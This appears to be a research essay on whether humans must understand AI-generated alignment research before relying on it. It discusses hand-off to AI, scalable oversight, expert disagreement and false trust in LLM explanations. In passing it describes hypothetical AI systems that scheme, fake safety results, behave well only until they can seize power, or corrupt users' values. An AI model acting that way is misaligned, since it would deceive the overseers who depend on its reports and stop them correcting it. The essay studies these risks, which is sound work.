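At odds of 1,024 to 1, the chance that the system is scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. In the extreme case, they only restate what follows from that theory. The first paper then doubles the odds of scheming and the other nine add nothing, so the odds are 2 to 1 against, or a 33% chance.

A case in between is probably more realistic. Let the reader be 90% sure of the theory. If it is right, the ten papers are independent and count in full. If it is wrong, they are worthless and the odds go back to even. Leaving aside whether the papers' results should change her confidence in the theory, the chance of scheming is now

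0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This figure is about fifty times as high as for ten independent papers, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. Another hundred papers that assume the theory could not bring it below 5%, but a good argument about the theory itself could, and that argument may well have to be conceptual.

The assumptions that papers share are not always easy to see. Two papers that use the same technique are clearly linked, but a group of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. A developer could make the papers easier to assess together by having an AI pick out a few key ones, or condense them all into a few new ones, but would then have to trust the AI's choice of what matters.

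If ten researchers read one AI's analysis of agency and all find it convincing, their agreement is much weaker evidence that it is correct than if each had reached the same view separately. The better a mistaken analysis explains its view to readers, the fewer people will be left who might notice the mistake.

### Claims that nobody can safely try out

Some claims about alignment do make predictions, but testing them directly could be disastrous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, Charlie Griffin describes this problem as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but a patient may die before anyone learns that it doesn't. Experiments in a petri dish are safe, but they may not show what the drug would do in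 a person.

Griffin thinks this trade-off is much less severe for AI trained to make money. A developer could train a system to increase the value of an imaginary portfolio, then a real portfolio, and then a whole company. Each step is more informative but riskier, and even an irresponsible company could probably fail several times and learn from it. Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence and correct its training after a catastrophe. They can safely ask people whether a piece of research looks good, but reviewers will still miss some mistakes.

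A claim can be factual and still be unsafe to test. "A system trained in this way won't try to seize power, even when it could succeed" is as factual as any claim about a drug. But as long as nobody dares to test it directly, people have to judge much of the case for it by thinking and arguing, as they would judge a philosophical claim. Questions such as whether a delivery-planning program reasons about the real world are safe to get wrong, but there is no outcome to observe.

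As Griffin says, how much this matters depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the current model may be a good guide to the next. One commenter on his note is reassured that progress has so far been fast but continuous. That is reassuring about abilities that grow gradually, but less so about a system that behaves well only until it has a real chance to misbehave.

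### Can an explanation give away a wrong answer?

People who can't check an answer may hope to judge it by the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this works, using high-school graduates and hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

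| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and a summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and the AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

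Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker claim. By the difference in the last column, full reasoning helped as much as arguments on both sides, and every kind of explanation was better than none. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so that 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. So could the 7-point improvement with arguments on both sides.

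The clearer finding is that no explanation made people good at spotting wrong answers, since every group accepted roughly half of them. People were also much more likely to accept an answer when they felt they understood how the AI had reached it, but they were no better at judging whether it was correct. After each problem, they rated whether the explanation had helped them understand the AI's reasoning. When people who saw the full reasoning found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues warn that the second group of answers happened to contain more wrong ones, so rejecting an answer was more often the right choice.

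A researcher who reads an AI's analysis of agency knows more about her subject than these participants knew about theirs, but nobody can check her judgement against a known answer afterwards. Asking the AI for the best case against its own analysis takes a minute, so even weak evidence that this helps may be reason enough to do it.

### Breakthroughs that weren't

In 2025, users of LessWrong and other forums described people who had become mistakenly convinced, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a scientific breakthrough. One LessWrong post, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, advised such people to show their work to a different model in a new conversation and ask for a critical assessment.

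These accounts are anecdotes, so they can't show how often this happens, especially since people who were talked out of a bad idea by a chatbot have little reason to post about it. But they are cases of false clarity, in which a person's theory seemed to explain a great deal and an AI kept agreeing with it. If the theory is about physics, a physicist can sometimes refute it with a short calculation. A new theory of agency is harder to refute, and a second model's opinion may be less independent than it seems, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

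### How far do experts agree?

When nobody can test a piece of research, people often rely on agreement among experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found little agreement about proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, members of the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

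Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with the other pair was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after talking. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both researchers found the text confusing. Better writing and more care would fix these. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

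To make a benchmark for AI systems, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had a confident preference and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched them 60% of the time, and almost all the other models did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

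A low score doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement, because the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and a model that judged better than they did could lose points for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and suspected that neither they nor the models could form a considered opinion. Some of the models' failures occurred because they gave too much weight, against their instructions, to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs they could compare.

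These proposals were for experiments, so someone could eventually run them and learn something about which was better. Researchers who disagree about two definitions of agency can't expect a similar result to help them choose.

People can agree more when the question is narrower and they have more time. For their index of conceptual reasoning, Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and rated the quality of each argument using a detailed rubric. When several people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people gave separate ratings and then spent seven to eight hours in discussion. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a model's score depends heavily on whether it agrees with her.

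Whether an objection weakens a particular claim is a much narrower question than which project deserves a year of someone's time. A team could check an AI's analysis by collecting objections and having several people rate each one separately. This should catch bad arguments, but it may miss a bad concept if everyone uses that concept to state their objections.

Cooper and colleagues also use a check that requires no opinion about the subject. If a model gives a claim a 30% probability, it can't consistently give a 40% probability that the claim and a second one are both true. Someone can spot such a contradiction, and so know that something is wrong, without knowing the right answer. But a false theory can be consistent, so a lack of contradictions does little to show that a theory is true.

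### Can experiments improve the checking of arguments?

Carlsmith's main hope for conceptual research is that empirical research can make people better at judging it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out who wrote it and how. People can likewise judge an AI's analysis by its content or by what they know about the AI, and experiments can improve both kinds of judgment.

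Researchers are developing scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate the content of work. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or an AI might divide a hard question into easier ones. Carlsmith suggests testing whether these methods catch mistakes planted in philosophical arguments. Researchers could also have AI systems forecast the future of a small simulated society, then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

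Researchers can learn about the AI itself by training it on problems whose answers they can check and measuring how it does on harder ones. They can also study its internal workings for signs of whether it is trying to be right or only to please. This evidence becomes more important as people lose the ability to judge the work directly, and after a hand-off people would depend on this evidence completely. If AI systems can do empirical alignment research as well as the best people, they can run a huge number of such experiments.

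Bowkis and colleagues also see scalable oversight and training on easier tasks as the leading options, but find problems with both. After training on easier tasks, researchers can't measure whether good performance has carried over to a harder task if they can't recognise good performance on it. When scalable oversight divides up a question, some parts still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different model, and experts may disagree about them. Recombining the answers also requires knowing how they depend on one another, as with the ten papers. Carlsmith thinks a large team of people with no training in physics would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it.

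Somebody also has to understand a mistake in order to plant it, but the mistakes that matter most in an analysis of agency may be ones that nobody has understood yet. A method that catches nine in ten planted errors could still miss a confusion that its designers share.

Such experiments are better at ruling methods out. If a debate between AI systems doesn't help ordinary readers find errors that philosophers have known about for decades, it probably won't help philosophers find new ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, another team looks for them with AI assistance, and the researchers record which kinds get through. Readers of an AI's analysis could then watch most closely for those kinds, though the list would contain only errors that somebody had thought of hiding.

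## Must humans understand a conceptual result for it to be useful?

If an AI's analysis of agency is right, and developers have good reason to think so, does anybody need to understand it? Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and patients benefited from it even though nobody knew how it worked until John Vane found out in 1971. If people can use a concept in the same way, AI systems could do the conceptual research and everyone else could rely on it.

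MIRI would say that humans must understand a conceptual result for it to be useful, because it wanted research that changes what people can think. But developers who only want safe systems don't have to share that aim, so a good case for human understanding has to show what would go wrong without it.

### The client and the expert

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes that case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client takes this to mean that drawing them is possible in principle.

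An expert who can't communicate with a client has only bad options. He can deliver something that looks right and hide the problems, or guess what the client really needs and perhaps guess wrong. The two may also wrongly believe they understood each other. When people have an AI do alignment research for them, Wentworth expects their own ignorance to limit the results more than the AI's ability does, since even a better expert can't fulfill an impossible request.

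Wentworth's AI example involves GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it received. Somebody asks it whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Developers now train models to answer questions, so this mistake is dated, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler anyway.

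A correct analysis can also answer the wrong question. Suppose a team wants to know which of its systems could do serious damage, and asks an AI which of them reason about the real world. The AI correctly says that a share-trading program doesn't, because the definition requires a system to have a model of itself and the program has none. Someone who understands the definition will see that the program could still crash a market, but someone who has only the list of verdicts may stop worrying about it.

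In these examples people also fail to notice that they have failed, so they can't improve by trial and error. Wentworth thinks better interfaces could prevent a fair number of such mistakes. He describes an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers looked identical and sat side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels while landing. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But the designer had to know which mistake the pilots were making, and the designer of an interface for alignment research would already need to know how people misunderstand that research.

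Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject, and even partial knowledge helps. A boss who had thought about AI failures other than deception would be more likely to question the GPT-3 answer, though she might still miss the problem. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to study its hardest parts first.

A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong replied that it is easier to follow an idea than to come up with it. Ana, for example, could check Cantor's argument even though she couldn't have invented it. The reviewer added that if this weren't generally true, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else either. This is a good reason to think that people can gain from an AI's research, but the gain comes from following the idea, so it doesn't show that they can do without understanding.

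### Whose answer counts?

Some questions in alignment concern what people want or ought to want. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He lists several ways to get them. People could answer the questions first and program the answers into an AI, or they could work out how philosophical reasoning works, which he calls solving metaphilosophy, and program that in. An AI could learn to reason from people, or humanity could stop and think for thousands of years. AI systems could also remain under the control of their users, some of whom would care about getting philosophy right. Dai finds it hard to see any of these going smoothly.

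Rohin Shah was most hopeful about leaving users in control. Dai replied that an AI might corrupt its users' values, even by accident. An AI that is unsure what its user wants has to ask, and the question may change the user's mind. Shah suggested that cautious users could tell the AI to hold back such questions until they had worked out, with its help, which ones were harmful. Dai doubted that an AI could help much with this unless people had already made progress on metaphilosophy. He wanted AI systems that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence against AI persuasion may take decades to develop.

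If Dai's worry is justified, human understanding is more important but less reliable. A researcher might explain an AI's argument about values, apply it to new cases and defend it in a seminar, and still have been led to a false conclusion. Withholding the argument wouldn't protect her if she adopted its conclusion anyway. She needs to be able to find the flaw in the argument, and that ability is the hardest part of usable understanding to test.

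*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) adds that some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people who disapprove of cruelty could extend their views in more than one way when deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may care a great deal that an AI extends those views as they would on reflection, even if they can't describe how they would do it. Aspirin works whether or not the patient would approve of the mechanism, but an account of manipulation may be right only if it fits what people would endorse.

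Carlsmith thinks it will often be impossible for an AI to ask people whether a concept applies to a case. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has to decide whether a complicated interaction with a million bots counts as manipulating somebody. It may be unable to explain the situation to any human. Or it may predict that people will say yes if it describes the case one way and no if it describes it another way, so that its choice of description influences the answer. If he is right, people can't insist on understanding every application of a concept, though they can still insist on understanding the concept itself and how it applies to cases they can follow.

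Carlsmith also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. A mistake about whether a hot dog is a sandwich harms nobody, but mistakes about manipulation, or about who governs after very powerful AI arrives, could be permanent. That is a reason to save human attention for irreversible decisions.

### Relying on what somebody else understands

Scientists rely every day on results they don't understand. A biologist, for example, may run a statistical test she couldn't derive. People can benefit from concepts in the same way. In 1948 Claude Shannon gave a precise definition of information, and engineers used the theory he built on it to write programs that compress data. Someone who sends a compressed photograph benefits from Shannon's clear thinking without having heard of him. Similarly, developers might build an AI's concept of deception into a program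 that flags deceptive answers. They could use the program without understanding the concept if it worked on cases where they already knew which answers were deceptive.

Still, somebody understood Shannon's theory, and when a program failed, an engineer could find out why. With the AI's concept of deception, the one who understands it might be another AI. People disagree mainly about whether that is good enough.

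Carlsmith thinks a conceptual result could be useful even if no human understands it. He wants developers to aim for AI systems that safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If unaided people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, these systems could too, and much faster. Critics call this getting AI to do our alignment homework, but he notes that hardly anyone makes the same complaint about using AI for cancer research. He agrees that whoever builds a superintelligence will need to understand it deeply, much as rocket engineers understand rockets. But by then the builders could be AIs, in which case humans wouldn't need that understanding.

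He distinguishes this goal from hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that AI-run alignment research is safe and good. AI systems could match the best researchers while people still supervised them. The research could even continue without waiting for people, who would read it as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem.

This arrangement works only if people understand the research well enough to tell when there is a problem. Otherwise, they are supervising in name only. Joshua Clymer describes how that might look in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), where AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. A supervisor who spent one minute on each task would need 167 hours to review a single day's output. She may still have to approve each release, but she wouldn't know if the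 agents had faked their safety results.

Clymer doesn't conclude that people must keep up. His aim as a safety researcher is to put himself out of a job, and he argues that handing over can be safer than staying in charge. Human supervisors leak secrets, make mistakes and sometimes collude. He would replace them under two conditions:

- **Capability.** The AI is better than they are at everything the job requires. Developers could test this by leaving a year of safety research out of its training data and seeing whether it makes the same discoveries.
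- **Trust.** The AI is as safe as it looks in tests, and will stay at least as safe as the people it replaces until the job is done.

Neither condition requires anyone to understand what the AI later concludes about agency. People would instead need evidence about the AI, as a patient looks for evidence that a surgeon is competent.

### Can people who can't judge the answers choose the expert?

Wentworth would reply that choosing an expert takes expertise too. In the comments on Clymer's post, Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could ever be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. He imagines that in 2020 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy wants an AI that will tell it if its view of when powerful AI will arrive is groundless. The funder can train the AI only on its own writings, and its judges always reward essays that reassure them, so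 the AI would learn to reassure them.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out". It compares the situation to the 2021 arguments about how fast AI would take off, when both sides made reasonable points and many listeners couldn't tell who was right.

Clymer answered with a scheme of small steps. Developers would build an AI that faithfully imitates Yudkowsky at work for three months. Copies of it would build an imitation that could work for six months, which would build one for twelve, and so on. Each imitation would have to judge only a successor slightly more capable than itself. It takes twelve doublings to get from three months to about a thousand years. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving what matters, the whole chain would succeed 89% of the time:

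0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

At 95% per step, the chance falls to 54%. Clymer hopes that errors won't build up like this, because each imitation would look for flaws and repair them. But an imitation that misjudges what counts as a flaw may repair the wrong things.

Another commenter objected that several people working for three months can't generally replace one person working for six, because some thoughts have to come after others. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expects developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then add some training in which AI helps people judge the work. Conceptual research would then depend on good performance carrying over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

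Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful about this in *Can AI do philosophy?*. It argues that people presumably know some things about philosophy, and that AI systems can plausibly copy whatever lets people know them. If so, AI systems may become good philosophers without a separate breakthrough. That would help meet Clymer's capability condition, but people would still have to judge whether the AI was using its ability honestly.

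To make that judgement, people have to decide what counts as faking good behaviour and whether a test is similar enough to the real job. Both questions are partly conceptual, so even if nobody needs to understand the AI's later work, somebody has to understand the case for trusting it. Clymer comes close to saying this. One of his strategies is to ask the AI whether people should trust it, and he writes that researchers should ideally know what the job involves before they rely on its answer.

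*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a position in between. It suggests that developers could defer to AI systems on some tasks before others. If the systems were trustworthy except at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems improved. The systems would also have to be good at conceptually confusing work, since much of their job would be to make their successors trustworthy. People would keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. Redwood Research thinks deferring in a hurry is hugely risky and would much rather have more time, but it expects human work to become too slow to matter soon after AI systems match top experts.

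### Right or wrong, understood or not

The disagreement is clearer if we ask separately whether an analysis is right and whether its readers understand it. In this table, "understand" means being able to explain and apply the analysis, since people can do both with a false theory.

| | Readers understand it | Readers don't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis is right | They drop bad questions, choose better ones and see where the idea stops applying. | Programs and other AI systems may use it well. People apply it to the wrong cases, or abandon it at the first clever objection. |
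| The analysis is wrong | Somebody may find the mistake while trying out new cases. If nobody does, people teach it and build on it, as physicists did with the aether. | The mistake passes into benchmarks and further analyses. People learn of it only if something visibly fails. |

A research team can make progress with a correct analysis that nobody understands, provided it has some other reason to trust the analysis, such as verification by a proof checker. Without a proof checker or some equivalent, the team can't distinguish a correct analysis from a wrong one, and will feel equally confident, or equally lost, in both cases.

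Understanding an analysis doesn't always help when the analysis is wrong. A team that has mastered a false theory may defend it better and take longer to abandon it than a team that never fully understood it. Human understanding protects a research programme from errors only to the extent that readers can find them.

How much that protection is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it writes 100 analyses and 90 are right. Readers who understand them reject half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. That means rejecting five bad analyses and four or five good ones, which seems a fair trade. If a better AI gets 99 right, the same readers reject half a bad analysis on average and about five good ones. Their checking then helps only if accepting a bad analysis does at least about ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

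That may well be true of an analysis that helps decide whether to release a powerful system, but it is probably false of one that only suggests an idea for a paper. (These figures are invented, and the team could reconsider anything it rejected.) So Clymer's case for stepping aside gets stronger as AI systems improve, provided people can recognize the improvement. Wentworth's point about choosing the next question also holds only as long as people choose it. Dai's and Carlsmith's concern with values doesn't fade in the same way, because people's own wishes still matter when an AI becomes more accurate.

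### Which tasks can people delegate?

Taken strictly, Wentworth's position implies that people should delegate only work they know enough to judge, and spend much of their own time on the hardest conceptual questions. Clymer's implies that they should study whether AI systems are trustworthy and leave most of the rest to those systems. Both want people to understand something well before they delegate, but Wentworth has in mind the work itself, while Clymer has in mind whether the AI systems can be trusted.

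Developers can delegate a conceptual task outright if a person can recognise a good result without having mastered the subject. Finding counterexamples is one such task. If an AI suggests the laptop's power manager as a counterexample to the six-page definition, a reader can see the problem in a minute. But if the AI reports that it found no counterexamples, the reader can't tell whether none exist or the AI missed them. An AI can also draw up ten rival definitions, list the assumptions behind an argument, look for a clearer idea in another field, or turn an agreed statement into a formal proof. A poor result in these tasks wastes some time but doesn't commit anyone to accepting it.

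Other tasks need at least one person who can pass an unaided test. They include:

- adopting a definition that a benchmark will use to score models;
- declaring that a question is confused or settled, so that people stop working on it;
- deciding that tests on one model tell us about a more capable one;
- accepting the case for a hand-off.

In each of these cases, a mistake would shape later work that nobody has reason to re-examine. The person who passes the test should also have the authority to say no. Wentworth's boss made the mistake because she had the authority to decide but lacked the understanding.

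One such person may not be enough for a hand-off. If everyone else relies on her, they are in the position of the boy who trusted his father about the faulty wiring. She may also have learned everything she knows about the subject from the AI. It would be safer to have several people who had worked on the problem independently before reading the AI's account.

Passing a test isn't enough for decisions about values. A reader might fully understand an AI's theory of manipulation and still reject it, and on some questions her rejection may be part of what makes the theory wrong. AI systems can lay out the options and their consequences, but people have to choose among them, at least when the choice would be hard to reverse.

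### How much time does reading take?

Requiring a human reader puts a limit on how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a piece of conceptual work takes a researcher 45 days, and a colleague needs another 5 to understand it well enough to pass an unaided test. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems as capable as top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times the speed, the AI finishes its part in a day and a half, but the colleague still needs 5 days:

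(45 + 5) / (45/30 + 5) = 50 / 6.5 ≈ 7.7

The work as a whole goes about eight times faster, not thirty. Even an AI that finished instantly could make it only ten times faster. If a better explanation halved the reading time, the speed-up would be 50 / 4 = 12.5. Past a certain point, then, a developer gains more from clearer explanations than from faster AI. But the explanation has to save time without lowering the reader's score on the test, and a text that reads smoothly may only make her feel ready sooner.

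AIs could write conceptual analyses faster than the researchers in a field can read them. If 20 researchers each spend 100 days a year on reading, and each analysis takes five days to absorb, they can get through 400 a year. One AI that takes a day and a half over each would write about 240 a year, so two would produce more than the researchers could read. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a speaker predicts an era of science in which "we are producing more, but understanding less". The researchers would have to choose what to read, and it makes sense to start with the analyses that the most later work depends on.

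The AI could keep working while people read, as Carlsmith suggests. In the 5 days that the colleague needs, it would do the equivalent of 150 days of further work. If she finds a flaw in the basic concept, much of that work may be useless, but the AI can redo it in another 5 days. The delay does little harm as long as nobody has acted on the results. It would be reasonable to continue the research before readers have caught up, but to hold back any release of a new system until they have.

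### Can experiments wait for an explanation?

People have more freedom to use empirical results before understanding them. A developer can try one of the training methods from Chen and colleagues' study, measure the effect on its own model, and look for the explanation later. Readers' understanding doesn't limit the speed-up in the same way, because developers can do much of the checking by measurement.

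Developers can use a conceptual result without understanding it only in cases close to those they have measured. Suppose a method cuts the share of deceptive answers on a benchmark from 12% to 3%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of question in the benchmark. Developers can test this with other kinds of questions, but somebody has to think of the second explanation first, and has to know what honesty means to choose the questions.

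In Wentworth's GPT-3 example, too, the colleague with the interpretability tools ran a sound test and reported a true result, but the boss misunderstood what the result was about. An engineer can delegate the whole job of lowering a score, but needs to understand what the score measures to know whether a system is safe to release.

A conceptual result can also be useful without being understood. If an AI's definition of deception leads to a detector that works on thousands of cases with known answers, developers can use the detector before anyone understands the definition, much as doctors used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. For cases unlike the ones tested, they would again need someone who could explain why the detector should work.
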